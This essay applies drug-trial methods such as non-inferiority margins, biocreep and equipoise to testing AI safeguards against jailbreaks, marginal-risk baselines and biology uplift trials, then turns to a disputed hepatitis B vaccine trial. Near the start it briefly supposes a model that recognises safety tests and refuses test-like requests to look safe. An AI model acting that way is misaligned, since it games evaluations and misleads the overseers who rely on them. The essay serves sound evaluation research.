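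An attack success rate near 100% also hides differences. The same jailbreak succeeded against DeepSeek-MoE-16B about 94% of the time with the model's usual 6 experts, and halving the number of experts did not change that rate significantly. With another jailbreak, which succeeded 37.5% of the time with 6 experts, halving the number raised attack success by almost 14 percentage points.

A model that recognises safety tests could produce the same false reassurance. If it refuses every request that looks like part of a test, attack success will be near zero with either safeguard or with none, so the test can't show which safeguard would protect real users better.

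### Careless testing helps the new treatment

Many mistakes in running a test shrink the difference between the arms. In a superiority test this makes success less likely, so researchers have a strong reason to avoid such mistakes. In a non-inferiority test it makes success *more* likely. The FDA's 2001 guideline lists several, and most of them have counterparts in tests of models:

| Fault in a drug trial | Counterpart in a test of safeguards |
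|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug | A bug leaves the safeguards off for some prompts |
| Patients would have recovered anyway | The model would refuse the prompts without any safeguard |
| Patients take other effective medicines | A separate filter blocks harmful answers in both arms |
| Patients don't have the disease | Some of the "harmful" prompts are harmless |
| Doctors expect every patient to improve | The judge tends to label answers as safe |

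A simple fault in the test can reverse its result. Suppose the true rate of successful attacks is 20% with the new safeguard and 10% with the current one. The loss of 10 points is far above the margin of 4.5. But if 70% of the test prompts are too weak to ever get a harmful answer from the model, the measured rates fall to 6% and 3%. With 2,000 prompts per arm, the upper bound on the loss is then about 4.3 points, and the new safeguard passes. A judge that missed 70% of harmful answers would have the same effect.

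Careless errors that add random variation without shrinking the difference make it harder for the new treatment to pass, because they widen the confidence interval and make it more likely to cross the margin. Other errors make passing easier, and a researcher who wants the treatment to pass has little reason to look for them. A reader can check for some of these by asking how often the model gives harmful answers to the same prompts without a safeguard.

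### The constancy assumption

M1 comes from earlier tests, so using it in a new test means assuming that the comparator still works as well as it did then. This is called the constancy assumption. Researchers have to argue for it by showing that the old and new tests are similar, including in their patients, the dose and how they measure the outcome.

It can fail even if the drug stays the same. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. Trials repeatedly showed that they reduced deaths from heart failure when added to the standard medicines of the time. Doctors have since added other effective drugs to standard treatment, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would have the same effect on top of those.

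AI models change much faster than standard medical treatment. In the invented example, suppose the company has retrained its model to refuse more since it measured the 50-point effect, and the undefended model now answers only 12% of harmful requests. The current safeguard still scores 10%, so its effect has shrunk to two points, less than the margin of 4.5. The cheaper safeguard scores 12%, the same as the undefended model, so it has no effect. It would still pass the test with 2,000 prompts, and neither arm's score would give the company a reason to suspect a problem.

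Sometimes the comparator's score does signal a problem. The FDA advises researchers to look for clearly unusual results with the active control. If the undefended model's rate had fallen to 24% and the current safeguard still stopped five-sixths of the successful attacks, the safeguard would score 4% instead of 10%. Its effect would be 20 points, and a margin of 4.5 points would allow a loss of more than a fifth of that effect.

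In this second case a relative margin would work better than an absolute one. The FDA observes that relative measures are often more stable when the background rate changes. A relative margin doesn't help in the first case, because the safeguard's relative effect has also collapsed. The European Medicines Agency recommends a stricter margin if researchers expect constancy to fail to some degree, but the company would first have to know that something had changed.

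### Adding an arm without the safeguard

A three-arm trial avoids most of these difficulties by comparing the new treatment, the active comparator and a placebo at the same time. If the comparator beats the placebo by about as much as in earlier trials, the trial has assay sensitivity, and researchers don't have to assume that an old estimate still applies. The European Medicines Agency considers this the best design scientifically but often hard to justify ethically, because some patients go without a treatment that works.

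For models, the third arm usually means running the same prompts with the safeguard switched off in a contained test, which avoids the clinical problem of leaving patients untreated. Guo and colleagues' test of TRAJSAFE included such an arm. In the invented example, a third arm would show that the undefended model scores 12%.

The extra arm can also reduce the total number of prompts. Let *P*, *C* and *T* be attack success with no safeguard, the current one and the new one. The new safeguard keeps at least 90% of the current one's effect if

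*T* − *C* ≤ 0.1 × (*P* − *C*).

With rates of 60%, 10% and 12%, the left side is 2 points and the right side is 5, so the new safeguard is within the limit by 3 points. With 1,000 prompts per arm, the 95% interval for this 3-point difference runs from about 0.4 to 5.6, so the safeguard passes. It failed the two-arm test with the same number of prompts per arm because that test required a cautious estimate of an older effect. The undefended arm contributes little to the uncertainty, so the safeguard would still pass with only 100 prompts in that arm.

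An undefended arm shows that a test can detect a large effect, such as 50 points, but it may not show that the test can detect a loss of 4.5 points. Developers can check this directly by adding an arm with a deliberately weakened version of the current safeguard, switched off at random for 9% of prompts. That should raise attack success by about 4.5 points, which is the margin, so this version should rarely pass a good test. Drug researchers could not run this check, because they would have to give patients a drug deliberately made unacceptably weak.

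Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a three-arm design to test their own remedy, SafeStart. They had found that most of the damage to refusals arises in the prompt and the opening of the answer, so SafeStart runs all the usual experts while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens, and fewer after that. The comparator was the original model, and the third arm used fewer experts throughout. They ran all three on 889 new requests under a jailbreak, with an analysis they had fixed before generating any answers.

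| Model | Rise in attack success with fewer experts | Rise with SafeStart | Upper bound with SafeStart | Share of the rise removed | Non-inferior by 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 97% | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 92% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 56% | No |

The two passes are convincing because the same test clearly detected the damage in the third arm, which lacked the remedy. The study used a 90% interval, which is less strict than the regulators' 95%, but both models would also pass at 95%, with upper bounds of roughly 2.0 and 2.4 points. SafeStart removed more than half of the rise in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but that model failed because the test couldn't rule out an unacceptable loss.

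Tests of side effects need a different kind of extra arm. To show that a safety method doesn't reduce a model's abilities, a developer compares the model with the method to the same model without it. There is no M1, because the undefended model has no treatment effect to preserve, so the margin depends entirely on how much ability users would be willing to lose. Adding an undefended arm can't establish assay sensitivity, because that arm is already the comparator. For drugs, the FDA recommends adding a treatment known to cause the side effect. A developer could similarly add a model with a known, moderate loss of ability. If the test can't distinguish that model from the undefended one, a small difference between the defended and undefended models doesn't show that the safety method preserves ability.

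### How much loss is acceptable?

M1 can come from statistics, but M2 is a judgement, and drug companies have long disputed how the FDA makes it. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the industry's main concerns about the 2010 draft included its "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined M2, and that the final version did not redefine it.

In its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry also objected to the double standard, arguing that the standard of proof should be the same whether a trial compares a drug with a placebo or with another drug. In a placebo-controlled trial, a drug only has to beat the placebo, but a drug that has to meet M2 must also preserve part of a rival's effect. The safeguard that lets through 30% of attacks would easily beat having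 no safeguard, but it fails to meet M2. Some critics added that M2 amounts to a standard of comparative effectiveness, which American drug law doesn't contain.

The FDA replies that researchers use these trials mainly when withholding an effective treatment would be unethical, and that for the same reason, a new drug that loses most of that treatment's effect usually wouldn't be acceptable. The agency also cites a 1995 government statement that a new drug must be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm, or is serious and contagious.

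Both sides are partly right, and for AI the answer depends on what the developer would otherwise do. A developer with no safeguard can reasonably ask only whether a cheap one helps. If the developer already runs a better safeguard, replacing it with the cheap one would remove protection that users now have, so M2 is the relevant margin.

Regulators also differ over how to set the margin. The FDA accepts either an absolute difference, which is typical for antibiotics, or a fraction of the comparator's effect, which is typical for heart drugs. The European Medicines Agency's draft accepts a fraction for showing that a new drug works at all, where it provides some protection if the constancy assumption fails. To show that a loss is clinically acceptable, however, researchers also have to consider what it would mean for patients, because a large loss can be unacceptable even when the comparator's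 effect is large.

The invented example supports the European view. Requiring a replacement to keep 90% of the effect still allows a rise of 4.5 points, which is 45% more harmful answers when the starting rate is 10%. The allowed relative increase grows as the current safeguard gets better. If the safeguard cut attack success from 60% to 1%, M1 would be about 55 points and M2 about 5.5. The replacement could then let through more than six times as many attacks, and a series of such replacements could weaken protection further.

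The argument for a fraction is that it ties the margin to evidence and makes it harder for a company to choose whatever number it expects to achieve. An absolute margin can be just as arbitrary. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used three points for every model and fixed that margin after two of the models had already run, although they settled the analysis of the 889 new requests in advance. Developers could use both kinds of limit by requiring a new safeguard to keep 90% of the effect and allow at most, say, a tenth more harmful answers.

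A strict margin requires a large test. To rule out a rise of half a percentage point from a rate of 1%, a developer would need about 6,200 prompts per arm for an 80% chance of passing, assuming the two safeguards are equally good. The European Medicines Agency says that if a trial of the necessary size isn't feasible, researchers should admit that they can't show non-inferiority rather than pick a margin they can reach. It also discourages researchers from turning a failed superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial, partly because they may choose the margin to suit the data. Extra prompts are usually much easier to find than extra patients, so a developer has less reason to accept a loose margin.

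The FDA and the European Medicines Agency still disagree about whether a new drug's other advantages can justify a larger M2. The FDA says they may if researchers have shown an important one, for example in safety. The European agency doesn't let researchers widen the margin for advantages they merely expect. It would rather they demonstrate the advantage in the trial and weigh it against the loss afterwards.

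A cheaper safeguard raises the same issue, because its developer may argue that the savings will pay for better protection elsewhere. If the savings would pay for people to review borderline cases, the company can test that claim by comparing the cheaper safeguard plus those reviewers with the current safeguard alone. The margin stays at 4.5 points.

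## Comparators that change over time

A company that replaces a safeguard will test the next candidate against the replacement. If the replacement was slightly worse than the original, the next candidate has a slightly easier comparator, and so does every candidate after it. Medical researchers call the resulting loss of effectiveness biocreep. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes it with three drugs. Drug A is clearly more effective than a placebo. Drug B then proves non-inferior to A, and drug C proves non-inferior to B. If the non-inferiority margins were too large, C may be less effective than A, and perhaps even than a placebo, although every trial in the chain succeeded.

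### Ten replacements

In the earlier invented example, a safeguard cuts attack success from 60% to 10%, and the company accepts a loss of up to 4.5 points. Suppose the company replaces the safeguard ten times, and each new one is truly 2 points worse than the last.

| Replacement | Attack success | Loss against the previous safeguard | Loss against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | | |
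| 1st | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2nd | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3rd | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 5th | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10th | 30% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every replacement should pass, because its true loss is well below the margin. Yet three times as many attacks succeed at the end as at the beginning, and after 25 replacements the safeguard would do nothing. Larger tests don't prevent this decline, because they let the company measure a 2-point loss more precisely, which makes each replacement more likely to pass.

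Expressing the margin as a share of the comparator's effect slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If each replacement keeps exactly 90% of its predecessor's effect, the original 50 points of protection shrink to about 17 after ten replacements. That is a worst case, because a safeguard that loses exactly the permitted amount rarely passes the test.

An undefended arm in each test would make the decline visible. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, notes that biocreep can occur even in a chain of well-designed trials, because without a placebo nobody measures how much effect remains. With an undefended arm, the company in the example could see its protection fall from 50 points to 30, but all ten candidates would still pass because the pass rule compares each one with the current safeguard.

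### How often it happens

Real replacements are sometimes better than what they replace, and the gains may offset the losses. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated this with drug trials. Each run began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs whose true effects varied at random. A new drug had to keep at least half of the comparator's effect. The study repeated each set-up 1,000 times and counted the runs in which an ineffective drug won approval.

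The table shows a pessimistic set-up, in which the new drugs were on average much weaker than the first one. Small trials ended after 100 patients had the outcome being studied, such as death, and large ones after 500.

| Effect of a given drug from trial to trial | Runs with an ineffective drug approved, small trials | Large trials |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varies at random | 13.3% | 3.5% |
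| Shrinks steadily | 16.3% | 10.2% |

Biocreep was rare when drugs' effects stayed constant, and in several more favourable set-ups it never occurred. It became much more common when those effects changed, and large trials then gave less protection against it.

The source of the new drugs mattered even more. In one set-up with steadily shrinking effects, no ineffective drug was approved in any run when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed. When new drugs were slightly weaker, on average, than the current standard, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of runs and a harmful one in 13%. Everson-Stewart and Emerson had in mind companies that modify an existing drug to reduce its side effects and lose a little effectiveness. An AI company that repeatedly makes a smaller, cheaper copy of its current monitor would be in much the same position.

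These figures may be too low for such a company. In most of the simulations, an approved drug became the next comparator only if its *estimated* effect was larger than the current comparator's. A company that adopts a cheaper safeguard despite a slightly worse score skips that check.

Evidence from real trials is less direct. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 non-inferiority trials to calculate how likely each trial was to accept a treatment that was truly worse than its comparator. The median was 56%, but this depends on their assumption that 69% of new treatments were worse. Under that assumption, an average of 52% of the treatments that passed would still be worse. Many would be only slightly worse, but small losses can add up to biocreep.

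GAO looked for biocreep in new drug applications submitted to the FDA between 2002 and 2009. The FDA had approved 18 of them based on non-inferiority trials, most often with a margin of 10 percentage points. *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (FDA Law Blog, 2010) says the audit found no evidence of biocreep. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of these drugs had no placebo-controlled trial that could have revealed it. But the FDA's practice probably helps prevent biocreep. Its officials told GAO that later trials would most likely use the original control again, unless the newer drug had proved superior. In one case, FDA reviewers noted that a drug they were approving would be unsuitable as a control in future trials.

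Medical devices may be at greater risk of biocreep, a gradual loss of effectiveness over successive generations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that in many comparisons of stents or artificial valves from different manufacturers, the new device had no clear benefit to offset a loss of effectiveness. Some of these trials still allowed the new device to have over 50% more bad outcomes than its comparator. The review warns that biocreep could occur if researchers test each generation only against the one before.

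### Going back to the original

The usual remedy is to keep comparing with the original treatment, or with the best one available. In the ten-replacement example, the first replacement would pass as before. The second, with a true loss of 4 points, would pass only about 8% of the time in a test with 2,450 prompts per arm. The third, whose true loss is outside the margin, would almost never pass. The 4.5-point margin then limits the total loss across the series rather than the loss at each replacement.

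Drug researchers often can't follow this advice fully. The original drug may no longer be in use, and the European Medicines Agency warns that standard care may have changed since an older comparator's main trials. As a partial remedy, *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original comparator's placebo-controlled trials. Any error in those trials then affects every later comparison. In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations, chains of trials that ended in an ineffective drug tended to start with one that had overestimated the first drug's effect by an unusually large amount.

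AI developers can get a better comparison by storing the original safeguard and running it on the same new prompts as its latest replacement. If the safeguard is part of the model's weights, the developer has to run the whole old model, so the comparison also includes every other difference between the two models.

The original safeguard may also have become a poor comparator. If attackers have found a jailbreak that defeats it completely, even a mediocre replacement would look excellent. A developer can guard against this by running several past safeguards and comparing the new one with whichever does best on current attacks. In the simulations, choosing the drug with the best estimated effect as the comparator made little difference, partly because those estimates came from long chains of earlier trials and a high estimate could be due to luck. A developer can avoid such chains by testing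 all the candidates side by side.

Comparators can also become *stronger* over time. The FDA notes that each new type of heart failure drug had to show a benefit on top of those already established. Similarly, a monitor tested on top of five existing safeguards may show a small effect even if it would have had a large one by itself. That small effect is the right figure for deciding whether to add the monitor, but it gives little indication of what would happen if a company later removed the other five safeguards.

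### The previous model as comparator

Comparing a new model's safety with its predecessor's helps a company decide whether to ship an update. But over a long series of updates, safety can steadily decline even if each model is about as safe as the last one.

Readers usually can't work out the overall change from the first model to the latest by adding up the published differences, because each report may use different prompts or a different judge. Someone has to run both models on the same test. Anyone can do that if the weights are published, but with a closed model, outsiders depend on the company to keep the old version available.

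Comparing a model with its predecessor is even less suitable for dangerous abilities, which are expected to grow steadily. A model that is slightly better than the last one at helping with a cyberattack may seem to need no new precautions, but the total increase could be large after several such steps.

### Marginal risk and its two baselines

Developers of large models often decide whether to release a new model based on its "marginal risk", the risk it adds relative to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, separates two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

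The difference grows with every release. Let *R*₀ be the chance that a certain kind of attacker succeeds without AI, *R*₁ the chance once the first model is available, *R*₂ the chance after the second, and so on. After six models,

*R*₆ − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*₆ − *R*₅).

Against a pre-AI baseline, the sixth model's marginal risk is the total increase from all six models. Against a post-AI baseline that includes the first five, it is only the increase from the sixth. Suppose a harmful attempt starts with a 1% chance of success, each model adds one percentage point, and developers have agreed not to release any model that adds more than two. With a post-AI baseline, all six models pass, and the chance of success reaches 7%. With a pre-AI baseline, the third model fails because it brings the total increase to three points.

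The 2025 paper describes this danger, in which each model appears to add little risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

There is also a good case for the post-AI baseline, because it measures what one developer's decision changes. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, refusing to release another one prevents little harm and deprives ordinary users of its benefits. With a pre-AI baseline, the risk attributed to the new model would include risk that exists without it.

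The argument that a new model adds little risk when equally capable models are already available is strongest when the existing models' weights are public, since nobody can recall them. It is weaker for closed models, whose developers can still add safeguards. If they did, the risk from existing models would fall, and a new release that had seemed to add nothing might be the easiest route for an attacker. The argument also depends on the developer's choice not influencing its rivals. If two companies are about to release equally capable models and each treats the other's as already available, both will report a marginal risk of zero, though together they are responsible for the whole increase. A company can also raise its own baseline by releasing a series of slightly stronger models.

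The post-AI baseline is reasonable for estimating what one release would change, provided the developer states which existing models it includes and what safeguards they have. It can't show whether the total risk is acceptable. A government deciding whether to require new protections, or an industry deciding when to slow down, needs a comparison with the pre-AI baseline. One study could make both comparisons if it had three arms: no AI, the best existing models, and the new model.

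### Trials with people

Measuring these risks requires estimating how much AI helps a person do something harmful. A human uplift study usually assigns people at random to work on a task with or without AI and compares their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that OpenAI has also used "uplift" for changes in performance from one model version to the next, which makes the comparator a previous model instead of a person without AI. The paper also notes that many current capability thresholds refer to increasing human abilities without saying whether the human baseline already includes AI.

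The research group Active Site ran the largest published trial of this kind on dual-use laboratory biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

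Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The difference is not significant, but with so few successes the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant in the full sample. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

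These results are for models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. In an account published by METR, which evaluates AI models, one of the researchers notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. According to the same account, the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters the team had asked, and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

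### What does "internet only" mean?

Hong and colleagues blocked AI models for the internet group on both the study's laptops and its network. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in that group said they had occasionally used AI tools to help with the study, and excluding those 4 people changed none of the conclusions. But keeping AI out of a control group is getting harder, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and some of the pages they link to are also AI-written. A control group can therefore still get some help from AI even if the trial blocks every chatbot.

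Such help makes a model look less dangerous than it is. If a share *s* of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, then

measured effect = (1 − *s*) × true effect.

If four of the 76 people in the control group benefited, a true uplift of 10 points would appear as at least 9.5. If half the group benefited fully, it would appear as five.

If people in the control group read AI summaries in their search results, whether that is a flaw depends on the baseline researchers want. It spoils a comparison with the world before AI, but it is how people search today. An ordinary search engine doesn't fully match either baseline, because it includes some AI but not the best available. For a pre-AI baseline, researchers would have to remove AI answers from the search results and perhaps restrict the control group to older pages. They could create a post-AI baseline by giving the control group the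 best existing models and withholding only the new one. Researchers should at least report whether the control group's search engine produced AI answers.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They repeatedly described baselines that shift over time, control groups with easy access to AI, and models that change mid-study. The sample is small and includes only one person from an AI company, and two of the interviewers also worked on the Active Site trial. Still, the interviews cover 16 studies, seven of them about worst-case misuse, and several of those studies may never be published.

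One interviewee complained that people confuse present and future skill at using AI. A trial measures how well people use AI for a task now, but a developer deciding on a release often wants to know how well they will use it in a few years, after more practice. In the Active Site trial, for example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models diagnose failed experiments.

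### Keeping an old model in the trial

METR's account proposes running a large trial about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the cost of such a trial is fixed, and adding another model for participants to use is relatively easy. Each trial in a series could therefore include an arm that uses the same old model.

That arm would help to answer the interviewee's two questions separately. Suppose 10% of people succeed with a certain model in one trial, 14% succeed with the same model two years later, and 22% succeed with a new model in the later trial. The total rise of 12 points then divides into

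(14% − 10%) + (22% − 14%) = 4 points + 8 points.

The 8 points come from a comparison within one trial and measure the new model's advantage over the old one. The 4 points suggest that people have become better at using AI, although differences in participants or laboratory conditions could also explain them. Without the old model as a comparator, a developer might attribute all 12 points to the new one. An internet-only arm in each trial would show whether people had also become more successful without a chatbot.

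This requires the old model to stay exactly the same. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers fix, or "pin", the version of the model they study and check whether participants follow the rules on AI use. Its 33 guidelines are based on five principles. Four of the principles concern whether a study measures the right thing, identifies the true cause, applies beyond its setting and uses sound statistics, and the fifth concerns transparency.

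To reduce false findings, it recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. This could backfire in safety research. A trial then needs about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting a given effect. If the trial's size is fixed, a dangerous model is less likely to produce a significant result, and a developer might mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of safety.

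To support a claim of safety, a trial should rule out an uplift above a limit fixed in advance, as in a non-inferiority test. With 6.6% of the internet group succeeding, a trial of about 80 people per arm has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point rise at the usual significance threshold. It would need about 390 people per arm to have the same chance of ruling out a five-point rise, assuming AI has no effect.

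## Equipoise: who bears the risk of the control arm

A larger trial gives a firmer answer, but it puts more people in whichever arm turns out to be worse. In medicine, those people's health may suffer, and doctors are supposed to give each patient the best treatment available. Researchers therefore have to justify assigning treatments at random. The usual justification is equipoise, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better.

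### Whose uncertainty counts

The law professor Charles Fried introduced the term "equipoise" into research ethics in 1974. The philosopher Alex John London explains in *Equipoise* (2020) that Fried held that a doctor owes each patient complete loyalty, and so may let a patient enter a randomised trial only if, in the doctor's own judgement, the treatments offer the same balance of expected benefit and harm. On this view, a doctor who thinks one of two drugs is even slightly better for the patient must prescribe it.

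Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called this exact balance "theoretical equipoise" and argued that it is too fragile to support a real trial. Researchers usually propose a trial because early evidence makes the new treatment look promising, so they already lean towards it. Even if they start out undecided, the first pair of patients with different outcomes will give them a preference, because that pair contributes as much to the final statistics as the last one does. Many trials keep the interim results from the doctors and show them only to an independent committee. Freedman objected that a doctor who agrees not to look at relevant results is like one who won't call the laboratory for a patient's test results. A breast cancer trial had recently collapsed because too few patients enrolled, and its investigators attributed much of the shortfall to their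 own preference for one of the arms.

Freedman's alternative was clinical equipoise, meaning honest disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment is better. A doctor who firmly prefers one treatment may still enrol patients if they accept that competent colleagues prefer the other. The doctor can tell patients about this preference, and may be obliged to if it is strong. Freedman reasoned that the profession as a whole sets the standard of good medicine, based on public evidence. A court would not find a doctor negligent for failing to act on a hunch that colleagues didn't share.

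London adds that forbidding the trial would protect nobody, because patients would still get A or B depending on which doctor they happened to see, and nobody would find out which was better.

Freedman's rule has two conditions. Clinical equipoise must exist when the trial starts, and the trial must be good enough that a successful result could reasonably be expected to end the disagreement. Most of the ethical debate concerns the first condition.

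### Is research a kind of treatment?

Many trials include procedures that carry some risk and have no medical benefit for the patient, such as extra tests that only the researchers need. No expert is uncertain about whether these procedures are good for the patient. Charles Weijer and Paul Miller, who defend clinical equipoise, apply it only to the treatments in a trial. They let an ethics committee weigh the extra procedures' risk to patients against the value of the knowledge.

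Critics of equipoise, including Franklin Miller and Howard Brody in 2003 and Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2010, consider that division arbitrary. They argue that if a committee may weigh a patient's welfare against the benefit to society when it approves an extra test, it may do the same for the treatments, which makes the equipoise rule unnecessary. In their view, judging research by a doctor's duty to a patient confuses research with treatment. Trials of remedies for baldness or mild hay fever support the critics. Effective remedies exist, so hardly any expert thinks a placebo is just as good, yet few people would object if an informed adult agreed to take a placebo for a few weeks.

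London accepts that the doctor's duty is a poor foundation. Taken literally, it would stop a surgeon from removing a kidney from a living donor. It also wouldn't apply to economists or public health researchers, who can harm people in their randomised trials without being their doctors. London instead starts from the idea that the people in a study are the moral equals of each other and of the people it is meant to help.

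London derives from this a revised rule that depends on which of a person's interests are at stake. *Basic* interests are the health and freedoms a person needs to pursue any plan of life. When illness threatens those, everyone in the trial must get something that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for them individually. Baldness affects only *personal* interests, which people may choose to sacrifice, so a baldness trial may use a placebo. Risks that serve only the research must not exceed those that society allows comparable volunteers, such as volunteer firefighters, to take.

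The two sides are closer in practice than they appear in the debate. London would allow a placebo even for a serious illness with an effective treatment, if no other design could answer the question and the risk stayed within the firefighters' limit. Both approaches therefore require judging how much risk is too much. London's also requires judging how many dissenting experts make a reasonable minority, which matters a great deal in a recent dispute over a vaccine trial.

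### The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau

Hepatitis B is a virus that can cause liver failure and liver cancer, and mothers can pass it to their babies at birth. The World Health Organization recommends a first dose of vaccine right after birth, but Guinea-Bissau gives it at six weeks and planned to introduce the birth dose by 2028. A Danish–Guinean research group wanted to run a trial before then with 14,000 newborns, half of whom would get the extra dose at birth. Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B vaccine at birth* describes the two arms as the "future policy" and the "current policy". The researchers accepted that the vaccine prevents hepatitis B and wanted to know whether giving it at birth has other effects on illness and death.

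The national ethics committee approved the trial in November 2025, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention granted it $1.6 million in December. In January 2026, the health minister announced that the trial was "suspended or cancelled" (Cullinan 2026, *‘Suspended or Cancelled’*). In February, the foreign minister told Reuters, "It's not going to happen, period" (quoted in CIDRAP, *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*).

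In Bandim Health Project's *Ethical Questions About the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau*, the investigators mainly argued that no child would get less than national policy provided, and half would get more. They also explicitly appealed to clinical equipoise, which in their view requires disagreement about a vaccine's *overall* benefits and risks, and can exist even if everyone agrees that the vaccine prevents its target disease. According to a BBC article republished as Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), earlier studies in The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau had raised questions about a possible link between the vaccine and higher mortality. The investigators added that most African countries had not introduced the birth dose and could use the results.

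WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* gives the fullest version of the critics' case. The birth dose prevents 70% to 95% of transmission from mother to child, and about 90% of babies infected during birth become chronic carriers. WHO saw no credible sign of danger that would justify withholding the dose from anyone, and it rejected the appeal to local practice, saying that "exploiting scarcity is not ethical". Other critics, writing for Retraction Watch (2026), cited the Declaration of Helsinki's rule that journals should not publish research that violates the declaration's principles.

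Public disagreement isn't clinical equipoise, so one of the investigators' arguments for equipoise is weak. They noted that some people accused them of withholding a vital vaccine and others of giving babies a harmful one, and they took this as a sign that evidence was lacking. Freedman's example was Laetrile, a quack cancer remedy that had political support but no backing from experts. He thought it would be unethical to test. The Guinea-Bissau case is less clear because the investigators are specialists who have studied the wider effects of vaccines for years, though their position went against WHO and the practice of more than 115 countries.

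London's rule is more useful here because it applies to each child separately. If a baby's mother carries the virus, hardly any expert would recommend waiting six weeks. If the mother has tested negative, the birth dose has less to prevent, and experts could more plausibly disagree about its overall effect. The original trial didn't test mothers, so it would have assigned some high-risk babies to the control arm without identifying them. The investigators had considered screening but worried about the obligations it would create towards mothers who tested positive, in a country without established long-term treatment programmes. WHO gave screening and vaccinating exposed newborns as an example of the minimum protection it expected.

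The August revision of Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) adds screening and a placebo. The placebo addresses WHO's scientific objection that the original design carried a high risk of bias, but it does not benefit the babies who receive it. The national ethics committee approved the revised trial in July and the University of Southern Denmark approved it in October, but the health minister said the suspension still applied. By November the BBC described the trial as cancelled, and officials were considering introducing the birth dose in early 2027.

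Freedman's second condition raises a separate doubt. According to a statement on a University of Washington website, the vaccine prevents cancers and cirrhosis that usually appear decades later, so a trial of young children would miss its main benefits. On its own, the trial would poorly measure the vaccine's overall effect. But other research has established those benefits, so officials could have weighed them against any early harm the trial found.

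### What people get and what they are owed

Both sides made claims about the effect of running the trial, which depends on what the trial is compared with. The investigators estimated that about 15% of the women had hepatitis B. If, for illustration, one in ten of those women would infect a baby who got no birth dose, about 105 of 7,000 babies would be infected without the dose, and giving it would prevent roughly 75 to 100 of those infections.

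| Alternative to the trial | Effect of running the trial |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets the birth dose | 75 to 100 fewer infections |
| All 14,000 babies get the birth dose | 75 to 100 more infections |

The investigators used the comparison in the first row, and their critics used the one in the second. The numbers could be much larger, because estimates of infection among children vary widely. WHO puts the rate at about 2% in children under five, while Cullinan puts it at about 11% by the age of 18 months.

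The phrase "standard of care" obscures this disagreement because it can mean either the care people get or the care they are owed. The care people get is the right comparator for measuring the effect of a new policy. A ministry deciding whether to introduce a birth dose wants to know what the dose would add to current practice. But that doesn't settle whether researchers may leave the control group with current practice. Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B Birth-Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau* (2026) argues that no universal rule obliges a trial to provide care that national policy doesn't yet include.

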